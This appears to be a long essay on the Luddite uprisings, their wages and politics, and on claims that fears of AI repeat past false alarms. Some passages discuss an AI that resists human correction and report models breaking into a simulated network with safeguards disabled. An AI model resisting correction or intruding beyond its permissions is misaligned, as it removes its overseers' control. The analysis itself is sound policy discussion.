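The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire worked at home on handlooms. Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom around 1787, but it did not work well. Manufacturers in Manchester tried an improved version in 1791, and the factory burned down in suspicious circumstances. By 1811 power looms could weave coarse calico at a profit, and the larger manufacturers began to install them.

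The weavers were working during a slump. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, which hurt cotton exports badly. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose as piece rates fell. The weavers tried to negotiate limits on power looms and failed.

The unrest that followed was much less orderly than in Nottinghamshire. In April 1812 crowds in Macclesfield and Manchester seized food. In Stockport a crowd smashed the windows of factories that had power looms, destroyed the looms in one of them and then toured the district behind two men in women's clothes who called themselves "General Ludd's wives". At Middleton some 3,000 people attacked Daniel Burton's weaving factory, and its defenders fatally wounded five of them. The crowd came back the next day, failed again to get into the mill and burned Burton's house. On 24 April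 rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

Even here there were signs of restraint. "General Justice" told the Stockport manufacturer that he had considered burning the factory at once but decided to give notice because other "Industrious Masters" rented parts of the building. The crowds also included people who had no weaving trade to protect. The seven men killed in the fighting that followed the Middleton attack were two cotton workers, two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

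### Parliament and the army

An act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation, but it had achieved nothing. On 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. At the third reading in the Commons six days later, according to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, one member who had no wish to defend the outrages asked whether the bill would stop them. The Nottingham town clerk, who wanted the Luddites crushed, had the same doubt. His informers had told him that they would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man.

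Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to oppose the bill. History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech* dates the speech to 27 February and calls him one of the few members of the establishment to defend them. "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" he asked. A few days later, according to Hansard, some peers entered a formal protest in the journals of the House against "indiscriminately inflicting the punishment of death". The bill became law on 20 March as *The Frame Breaking Act*, a temporary measure due to expire on 1 March 1814. The Nottinghamshire judges could not use it against men who had broken frames before it passed, so they tried those men under the old law and transported five.

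The knitters now went to Parliament themselves. Led by Gravenor Henson, they formed a committee and within days collected more than 10,000 signatures for a bill against "frauds and abuses" in their trade. The Commons weakened the bill, and on 24 July the Lords rejected it in an afternoon. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that with a minimum wage, masters would dismiss their workers in slack times instead of keeping them on at lower pay. He also thought it monstrous to ban a cheap article that was in great demand at home and abroad to make people buy a more expensive one. Lord Liverpool, the new prime minister, quoted the French phrase *laisser faire* and told the House, "It was to machinery that we owed our superiority in commerce and manufactures".

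Lauderdale's objections were serious, and he was right that a ban on cut-ups would have raised the price of stockings for poor customers. Liverpool's remark about machinery was less relevant, because the bill concerned pay and quality in a trade that had used the same basic machine since the sixteenth century. He treated a dispute about how people used a machine as a dispute about machinery in general, much as people later did when they used "Luddite" as an insult.

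The government also sent troops. Hobsbawm counts 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808, while Randall cites an estimate of 35,000. The figures differ mostly because they include different forces. The generals commanded roughly 13,000 men in the three regions, and local militia in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire may have added 24,000. General Maitland, who commanded around Manchester, used parades, night patrols and a network of spies, and some magistrates probably tortured suspects. In January 1813 a special court at York tried the Yorkshire prisoners. Historians agree that the mass hangings that month ended the main threat, although there were smaller outbreaks until 1816.

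### Bargaining, rebellion or obstruction

Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking was often "collective bargaining by riot". He was attacking an older view, which he still found in a 1950 history, that Luddism was "pointless" and "frenzied". In the century before Ludd, weavers, miners and seamen who had no lasting unions or strike funds had regularly destroyed their employers' property to win pay disputes. Breaking a machine also stopped anyone else from working it during the dispute. Hobsbawm wrote that in these cases there was no question of "hostility to machines as such".

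He accepted that other workers attacked machines to avoid being replaced by them, but thought that they too were selective. Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and broke the larger ones, which suited only factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble, apparently because the presses did not make them worse off.

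Hobsbawm's bargaining explanation fits the knitters very well. It fits the croppers less well, because they wanted to get rid of the shearing frame, not to win better terms from its owners. ITIF's 2015 definition of a Luddite as someone who tries to hold back new technologies therefore describes the croppers and the power-loom breakers reasonably accurately, at least for one or two machines. It hardly describes the knitters, who started the movement and gave it its name.

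Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, wanted to rescue the "Luddite cropper" and others like him from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their hostility to the new industry might have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy, but he refused to judge them only by how things turned out. He thought the Luddites were defending customs and legal protections that Parliament was abolishing, against the will of the people who depended on them, in favour of free markets. The knitters' charter and the croppers' lost statutes are good evidence for this view.

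Thompson also made a more controversial claim, about politics. In a passage that Randall quotes, he wrote that Luddism "trembled on the edge of ulterior revolutionary objectives". Malcolm Thomis disagreed. He thought the Luddites broke machines as a deliberate policy and had little to do with radical politics. Some evidence favours Thompson. The letter to the Holmfirth cloth finisher blames the Prince Regent and the prime minister for the country's miseries, and the man who swore in a government spy at Halifax was an old radical and a hatter, not a cropper. But in *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, Fitzwilliam, the king's representative in the West Riding, told the Home Office that July that the country was "not in that alarming state it has been supposed to be", and he had no reason to play down a revolution. John Dinwiddy concluded that trade and politics became mixed in the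 later stages in the north but not in the Midlands, which seems the most reasonable view.

People have seen the Luddites as an obstacle to progress since the movement began. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a poster signed by "An Old Weaver", who compares machine-breakers to ferrymen rioting against a new bridge. He argues that the bridge saved thousands of people time, trouble and tolls, and that improved machinery was likewise a "New Bridge" for sending British goods over the world. Whether he was really a weaver is unknown. His comparison works for the power loom, which did make cloth cheaper, but it leaves out what happened to the ferrymen.

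Hobsbawm gave examples to show that machine-breaking was not futile. Shearmen delayed mechanisation in Wiltshire by rioting in 1802, and threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale after farm labourers wrecked them in 1830. Burton gave up power looms after the attacks at Middleton. But if machine-breaking worked, historians who defend the Luddites have to accept that it held back machines that produced more with less labour, which is what the Old Weaver complained of. Hobsbawm thought that it could never have stopped industrial capitalism as a whole, so it probably did Britain little harm. The argument then depends on what the workers stood to lose.

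### What happened to the weavers' wages

The best wage figures are for the cotton handloom weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses a series in which a handloom weaver's weekly pay falls from 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Pay in the cotton factories hardly changed over the same years, rising from 121 pence to 124. The weavers went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to earning about a fifth less. Adjusted for prices, their pay more than halved, and by 1820 it was about a quarter of its level in the trade's best years, before 1800.

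A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings could buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

These numbers are rough. Weavers were paid by the piece, so their earnings varied a great deal. They probably worked longer hours as rates fell, which would make their loss worse than the weekly figures show. Some of the evidence comes from enquiries that the weavers had petitioned for, and they had a reason to exaggerate. But unsympathetic witnesses reported much the same decline, and Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse "incontrovertible".

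The cause of the fall in pay is less certain. *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a research summary from the MIT Stone Center, dates the deterioration to when factory weaving machines "became dominant", which is too late. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. By then, cotton factories employed about 11,000 weavers while some 240,000 people still wove by hand, and most of the fall in pay had already happened. Handloom weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers had grown by about 56,000 since 1806. The trade war had also damaged their markets. Power looms can explain only part of the fall before 1820, and very little of it before 1813.

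The weavers who attacked power looms in 1812 were mostly reacting to a machine that had not yet done them much harm, but they were right that it would. By 1830 a handloom weaver's weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

Acemoglu and Johnson connect this history with the economist David Ricardo. He told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book in which he said his opinions had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, although nobody has found a document in which he says so.

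Thompson argued that the weavers lost more than wages. Those who worked at home chose their own hours and worked alongside their families. He described going into a mill as a fall from "a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant". This may help explain why so many stayed at their looms after factory pay had overtaken theirs. A simpler reason is that they had few other places to work. Cotton factories employed about 126,000 people in 1820, roughly half the number of handloom weavers, and mill owners often preferred women and children, whom they could pay less.

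No comparable series covers the knitters or the croppers, so the weavers' figures cannot settle whether those two groups lost as much.

### What happened to British wages

Britain as a whole did better than the weavers, but its gains came slowly. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared growth in output per worker with growth in real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living. The pause is the period before about 1840, which Friedrich Engels described in his book on the English working class.

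| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen argues that in the first period, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits grew faster than wages. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled. Capitalists invested much of their profits. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output.

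Crafts (2020) recalculated the comparison with newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* and found a smaller gap. He estimates that output per worker rose by about 38 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 18 percent using Allen's price index. Other recent estimates put the rise in real wages at 35 or 46.5 percent, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

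Crafts's larger disagreement is about who gained. Labour's share of income depends on how wages compare with the prices of British output, whereas living standards depend on how they compare with the prices of what workers buy. These two sets of prices diverged because British manufactures, such as cotton cloth, were quickly getting cheaper. Measured against the prices of British output, wages roughly kept up with productivity, so labour's share hardly changed. Profits took a larger share, but mainly from landowners. Crafts also points out that the population was growing very fast, which in earlier times would have pushed wages down by about a quarter.

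It is fairly certain that the average worker's living standards rose slowly until about 1840, but much less certain that employers took the difference. Either way, the large gains came late for the Luddites. A cropper who was 30 when he attacked Rawfolds was 58 in 1840, if he was not hanged and lived that long. His grandchildren were much better off than he was, and machines were a large part of the reason.

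## The argument that fears of new machines have always been wrong

The accusation gets much of its force from the fact that the Luddites' grandchildren were better off than the Luddites. The argument is that people feared earlier machines, those machines made later generations richer, and so anyone who fears the next machine is probably making the same mistake. *Waiting for Skynet*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument briefly. It mentions a 1920 play about evil robots and a 1964 warning to President Johnson from scientists who expected "cybernation", or automation by computer, to put people out of work and make many of them poor. The essay argues that "robots do not rule the world" and that fifty years of computer automation have not made Americans poorer.

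That sentence dismisses two different fears. History is much better evidence against the fear that machines will take people's work than against the fear that they will take over.

### Jobs

The "Luddite fallacy" is economists' name for the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting mass unemployment. Atkinson tied the Luddite Award to this belief when ITIF announced the winners, saying that a country that wants more jobs and higher wages should be "accelerating AI development". He made his full case in HuffPost in 2016. He criticised the economists Paul Krugman and Larry Summers, among others, as well as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who welcomed digital technology in *The Second Machine Age* but expected it to replace much human work.

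Atkinson argued that when a firm buys a machine that lets it make the same goods with fewer workers, its costs fall, and it then cuts its prices or pays its remaining workers more. If lower prices attract enough new customers, the firm may end up employing more people than before. His example was American warehouse clubs in the 2000s, where productivity rose more than twice as fast as in the whole economy, prices fell, and employment grew faster than in almost any other sector. Demand for some things, such as funerals, cannot grow much when prices fall. In those cases, he argued, customers spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to produce.

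This is a good argument, and it explains why predictions of mass unemployment have failed so often. But the people who lose their jobs may not get the new ones, and the new jobs may pay less. Atkinson accepted that some workers would suffer and proposed extending federal help for people displaced by foreign trade to those displaced by technology.

He also discussed a study by Oxford researchers who, in his summary, expected technology to eliminate half of all jobs within two decades. He thought this very unlikely, partly because the researchers had counted fashion models and manicurists as easy to replace. Even if they were right, he wrote, productivity would grow by 3.75 percent a year, "only modestly faster" than its average over the last century.

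The figure of 3.75 percent is slightly too high. If half the workers can produce everything that all of them produce today, output per worker has doubled. Doubling in 20 years takes yearly growth of about 3.5 percent (2^(1/20) − 1), while growth of 3.75 percent would multiply output per worker by 2.09. That error is too small to matter, but the word "modestly" is harder to defend, because American productivity grew by roughly 2 percent a year over the twentieth century. At that rate, output per worker rises by about half in 20 years and takes 35 years to double.

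The sum also cannot show whether anyone is out of work. When output per worker doubles, an economy can produce twice as much with the same workforce or the same amount with half of it. The outcome depends on whether people spend their savings on things that other people make. Atkinson's example therefore relies on his main argument being true and adds little support to it.

### Ricardo's reply

Atkinson quoted David Ricardo as an early believer in the fallacy, but Ricardo had once believed roughly what Atkinson believes. In the 1821 chapter on machinery in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo illustrated his former view with stockings. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and people wanted only twice as many, some workers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire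 people to make something else.

Ricardo changed his mind about the effect on workers and explained why with an example. A capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, and he keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is no poorer. He takes his usual £2,000 profit from the necessities, which leaves only £5,500 for the next year's wages. As long as the machine and the smaller workforce keep earning him £2,000 a year, he has no reason to go back to spending £13,000 on wages.

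In this example, customers have not made the savings that Atkinson relies on, because the output of necessities has halved. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo still opposed stopping the machines. Inventions arrive gradually, he wrote, and the cheaper goods they produce allow capitalists to save more and eventually hire more people. He argued that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad and lose even more work. His position matches Atkinson's on policy and mostly on the long run. They differ on how badly workers could do in the meantime, a period that lasted the rest of many handloom weavers' working lives.

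### Employment in 2026

The evidence on AI so far supports Atkinson's view of total employment, but it is less encouraging for people starting their careers. Ten years after Atkinson counted Brynjolfsson among the Luddites, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But it also found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers.

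Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace human work rather than assist it. The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

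Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those national surveys to look for a jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. They thought this might be the first summer when workplaces used AI enough for its effects to show. They found no jump, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. The two results are compatible, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the first count but is not unemployed in the second.

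The European evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, report that French firms' permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute in Munich, also describes stable employment overall and falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, called these career starters "the first to feel the change".

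Atkinson (2023) told a US Senate forum that change in the labour market would "likely be gradual", and the totals are consistent with that. But they cover less than four years of a technology that is still improving quickly. He was also confident earlier partly because he believed almost all AI was "narrow", built to do one thing well. A system that can write software, draft a contract and answer customers is not narrow in that sense.

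### From losing jobs to losing control

Atkinson (2016), in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, set out to debunk five "myths" about AI: that it would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy their privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. He wrote that predictions of mass unemployment were "as wrong today as they have been in years past". He answered the fear of extinction by saying that people would be lucky if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich". He argued that AI systems are tools, no different from shovels or tractors.

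Failed predictions of unemployment are evidence of how workers, employers and customers respond when a machine makes labour more productive. Bostrom was concerned with whether people could correct a very capable machine that had reasons to prevent them, and the failed predictions are poor evidence about that. A power loom could deprive a weaver of his living, but it could not act to stop him from leaving the trade, petitioning Parliament or burning down the mill.

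Atkinson gave other reasons for dismissing the last myth. The processing power of silicon chips was improving more slowly, and he thought even major advances were very unlikely to produce a machine with human intellect and imagination. He argued that people would stay in control of any such machines they built, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". He believed this was already true of every technology on the market. He therefore wanted governments to assume that AI would be fundamentally good and to deal with its risks "if and when they arise", while paying for research to make it safer.

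Dealing with risks as they arise is sensible when people can fix the damage afterwards. If the damage is irreversible, the policy depends on nobody selling a dangerous technology, but companies have already sold several dangerous technologies.

### Warnings that proved right

*Late lessons from early warnings*, the 2001 European Environment Agency report that Maynard later cited against ITIF, collects 14 such cases, including asbestos and PCBs. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, glass-like particles and was injuring people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. The agency also describes a patient who told a Dr Murray that nine fellow workers had died, which nobody checked. In the agency's view, Murray had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm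 for evidence that there was no harm.

*Too Little Too Late*, a history of Britain's asbestos regulations of 1931, disputes part of this account, arguing that there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s and that the few scattered remarks before then look like a clear warning only in hindsight. This is a reasonable defence of the early inspectors, but it does not explain why Britain took about seventy more years to ban asbestos.

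Leaded petrol is a better example because experts openly disagreed about it from the beginning. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), many of them warned about its health effects in the United States in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and at its peak in the mid-1970s it put about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year. After countries phased it out, lead levels in children's blood fell quickly. This history is hard to reconcile with Atkinson's view of the marketplace.

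None of this shows how often warnings are right, because the agency chose hazards that everyone already knew were real, as it admitted in 2001. It had invited people from industry to submit cases of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable examples emerged. For the second report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four in which a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the rules on saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

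The agency's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" is too strong. Hansen and Tickner were counting mistaken regulations, so they excluded alarms that never led to regulation. That would exclude many famous panics about technology. Their work is useful evidence that regulators seldom act against imaginary dangers, but it cannot show what share of public fears come true.

### What twenty false alarms are worth

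Suppose someone collects twenty warnings about new technologies, all of which proved false, and wants to know how likely the next one is to be true. Under a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that every possible underlying frequency was equally likely before anyone looked at the record. After twenty false alarms, it gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. After 200 it gives 1 in 202, and the probability keeps falling with more false alarms but never reaches zero.

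Whether to act on the next alarm therefore depends on the stakes. A $10 million precaution that would certainly prevent the harm is a waste of money if the harm would cost $100 million, because the expected loss is about $4.5 million. But it is worth buying if the harm would cost $1 billion, which raises the expected loss to about $45 million. A precaution that works only half the time is worth taking if the harm would cost more than 44 times as much as the precaution. Somebody who accepts the whole record of false alarms can still reasonably pay for research on preventing a catastrophe.

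The estimate of 1 in 22 deserves little weight, because Laplace's rule assumes that the next alarm resembles the previous twenty, and people who warn about AI deny that it does. Whether 1 in 22 is too low or too high depends on whether their argument is better or worse than the usual argument against a new machine, and counting old alarms cannot show which it is.

Another problem with using history against fears of extinction is that no surviving society has an extinction in its records. Whether earlier technologies had one chance in a thousand of killing everybody or one in three, any surviving historians would find that it had never happened. Mass unemployment is different because people would survive to record it. The historical record is still useful to some extent, since a world full of extremely dangerous technologies would probably also have had many smaller disasters and narrow escapes.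 The gap in the evidence also doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

A sceptic can answer that any fear can be defended this way. In 1878 someone could have claimed that the phonograph had a 1 in 22 chance of ending humanity and demanded a ban. The objection is serious because, if high stakes were enough, governments would have to pay for endless precautions. Some of these would conflict, since one person fears that AI will kill everyone and another fears a plague that only AI could stop.

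People who want others to act on a fear therefore need to explain how the harm would come about and why ordinary correction would fail. For most of the old fears, the second explanation is weak. If novels had been ruining the young, parents and governments could have noticed and responded. Bostrom did explain why correction might fail. He may be wrong, but showing that would take evidence about AI systems, which the history of the phonograph doesn't provide.

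### ITIF's "tech panics"

ITIF returned to the historical argument a few months after ChatGPT became popular. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, Grady and Castro (2023) described a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology. In "Rising Panic", activists, threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread exaggerated fears. In "Deflating Fears", the public starts using the technology and sees its merits, and in "Moving On", the critics turn to something newer. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023) said that generative AI was late in the second stage. Grady and Castro advised governments not to make new laws aimed at generative AI until the fourth stage.

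Grady and Castro cite newspapers that blamed cheap novels for suicides and jazz for murder, and a Heidelberg physician who in 1927 blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, said in 1916 that films were a large cause of juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that there would probably be more crime without the cinema. Grady and Castro also point out that the technology critic Tristan Harris was wrong to claim that nobody had been upset about bicycles, since newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane.

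Their three main cases are printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. These are sensible comparisons for AI, which produces text, music and images, and they are a good reason to distrust claims that it will ruin art or corrupt the young. They are much less relevant to the fear of losing control of AI, because none of these earlier technologies pursues goals.

Grady and Castro concede that many past critics had "legitimate concerns", and that fears sometimes failed to come true because society and markets adapted. This weakens their count of false alarms. In 1942, for example, the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings, and it later wound down the ban in return for royalties. The musicians did better than they had feared, but that may have been partly because they acted on the fear, so the outcome doesn't show that their alarm was false.

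The cycle is also hard to test. Growing concern counts as "Rising Panic" and fading concern as "Deflating Fears", so every concern fits somewhere. Concern about asbestos grew for decades, and an observer could have placed it in "Rising Panic" for most of that time. Grady and Castro also judged at least one case too early. They list Bill Joy's *Wired* essay among the exposed fears because a more measured article, "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer", followed eight years later. Joy's date for intelligent robots was 2030, seven years after they wrote.

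### The forecast of 2015

ITIF's 2015 nomination relied on a forecast as well as on history. In the passage Price quotes, Atkinson named IBM's Watson and the Nest thermostat as examples of current AI and called it debatable whether such systems would ever develop "full autonomy". He wrote that "what should not be debatable" was that this future was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade", so worrying about it was premature.

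Russell and Tegmark replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that researchers' estimates ranged from never to not very far off. They also argued that even a distant danger could justify starting work early, because the hardest questions about controlling such systems might take decades to answer.

Atkinson never defined full autonomy, which makes his forecast difficult to score. Eleven years later, no AI system has taken over the world, and people still choose what the systems work on. But AI can now do far more on its own than a thermostat can. By late 2026, AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one, were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided,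 in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Even with those advantages, the models acted much more independently than the machines Atkinson had in mind.

Expert forecasts still vary widely. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, panellists estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, estimated a 65 percent chance that AI would reach a less demanding milestone before 2028. He calls it "Minimal AGI", a basic form of human-level general AI.

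Neither milestone amounts to full autonomy, and a machine that outperformed every lawyer and accountant might still follow instructions. But 2050 is only 35 years after Atkinson wrote, which is closer to the decade he mentioned than to the century. His word "premature" is also hard to reconcile with his support for safety work at the June 2015 panel.

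## The argument that warnings starve AI of funding and delay its benefits

Atkinson believed dangerous AI was about a century away, which would mean the warnings of 2014 and 2015 could do little good. He thought they were already doing harm. In the nominee report, he wrote that a continued campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control it. The Kurzweil Library also reprints his question about which legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". In January 2016, ITIF added that panic could discourage private investment.

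Atkinson offered little evidence that the warnings would reduce support for AI or slow its development, but parts of his argument can now be checked against ten more years of AI spending and one deliberate delay.

### Public fear

The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, closer to the oversight of medicines than to self-regulation by the industry. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its summary deserves some caution. Wanting regulation also does not necessarily mean that people are panicking about AI.

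The poll cannot show where the worry came from. Atkinson himself wrote that "paranoia about evil machines" had been part of popular culture for more than 200 years. If he was right, much of the worry would have existed without Musk and Hawking, although they may have made it more respectable.

### Funding since 2015

In their December 2015 reply, Russell and Tegmark pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate about its dangers heated up. They cited Musk's $10 million, the Leverhulme Foundation's another $15 million for safety research, and OpenAI's $1 billion, which they called "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history".

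Those sums now look tiny beside what the largest technology companies spend. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* puts the four companies' combined capital spending at $410 billion in 2025. In the spring they planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, and they have since raised that to as much as $740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists $220 billion from Amazon, up to $205 billion from Alphabet, about $170 billion from Microsoft and up to $145 billion from Meta. Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more, though some of that is presumably for rockets. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports that total for the same four companies and Oracle, with commitments that extend well beyond this year.

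Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and equipment, some of which serve ordinary cloud computing. ComSoc Techblog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) forecast that roughly 75 percent of this spending would be tied directly to AI in 2026. If the share was similar in 2025, the four companies spent about $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, or 300 times OpenAI's pledge. In late October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors feared that technology companies were spending too much on AI.

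AI funding grew enormously instead of drying up. Atkinson had written only that it "could potentially" dry up, but he gave this possibility as a reason for people to stop warning about AI.

The boom does not show that the warnings had no effect, because nobody knows what companies would have spent without them. If the warnings reduced spending in 2025 by a tenth, the four companies would have spent about $456 billion without them, and the $410 billion they did spend would still look like a boom. The figures also leave out government research grants, the funding a nervous legislator would cut. Cutting those grants would hurt university researchers but would probably do little to slow an industry that spends this much of its own money.

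### Whether the warnings speeded AI up

The warnings may even have increased the money and talent going into AI. One example is OpenAI, which Musk helped found while warning about AI.

Anthropic is another. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, entered the field in 2014 hoping that AI would help cure diseases, and was working on its risks by 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes founding the company on the theory that a careful developer could make the industry safer by example. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He also admits that this plan works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

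That admission is awkward for a man who worries about the speed of AI, which makes it fairly good evidence. It doesn't show how large the effect was, because many of Anthropic's recruits would have worked on AI somewhere else and investors would have found other companies to back. Still, it counts against ITIF's assumption that warnings could only reduce investment. Someone who warns that AI may overpower humanity is also saying that AI will be extremely powerful, and an investor may hear mainly the second part. Amodei's critics have accused him of both hype and "doomerism".

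### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

ITIF's best evidence comes from other technologies. In 2015 ITIF listed campaigners against genetically modified food alongside the AI "alarmists", and it could have added the opponents of nuclear power. Fear held back both technologies in some countries for decades.

In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Germany shut eight reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and closed its last three in April 2023, while still burning coal. The cost of building the plants cannot explain these decisions, because the owners had already paid it.

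Fear explains less of what happened in the United States. Utilities were cancelling reactors by the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction was getting more expensive. Opponents' lawsuits and stricter safety rules added to the expense, so the effects of fear and cost are hard to separate. The French had heard the same warnings but built more than fifty reactors, which supply roughly two-thirds of their electricity.

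Genetically modified crops are a clearer case. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later ruled that it had unduly delayed approvals. European farmers have grown only one modified crop at any scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, more than 90 percent of the maize and soya is genetically modified. American farmers chose these crops when they were allowed to, so European opposition probably accounts for most of the difference.

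Golden Rice, which scientists engineered around 1999 to supply vitamin A, is the example in which delay may have done the most harm, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow it only in 2021, and a court there revoked the permission in 2024. Opposition and heavy regulation caused part of the delay. But the first version also contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders later abandoned another version because it yielded poorly.

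These examples support Atkinson's claim that public fear can deprive people of a useful technology. They also suggest that accidents frighten people more than experts' warnings do, since Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged nuclear power more than any open letter did. Russell and Tegmark made a similar argument in 2015, when they said that local failures of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could reduce public confidence in AI and slow research. If they were right, safety work protects the field's funding.

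Opponents of reactors and modified crops also had an advantage that critics of AI lacked in 2015. A power station or a new crop needs a government's permission, so frightened voters can stop it by pressing the government to refuse. AI companies needed no such permission to train a model, but this may change. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes growing calls for restrictions in Washington, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. If Congress creates that power, officials could use it too cautiously, and the history of modified crops in Europe would become much more relevant to AI.

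### The cost of delay and "Astronomical Waste"

If warnings do slow AI down, people lose some of its benefits. In 2016, ITIF described the loss as slower income growth, slower progress in health care and the environment, and smaller improvements in many goods and services. The investor Marc Andreessen later described it as lost lives. People who want to slow AI down often accept that the loss is real. Amodei asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

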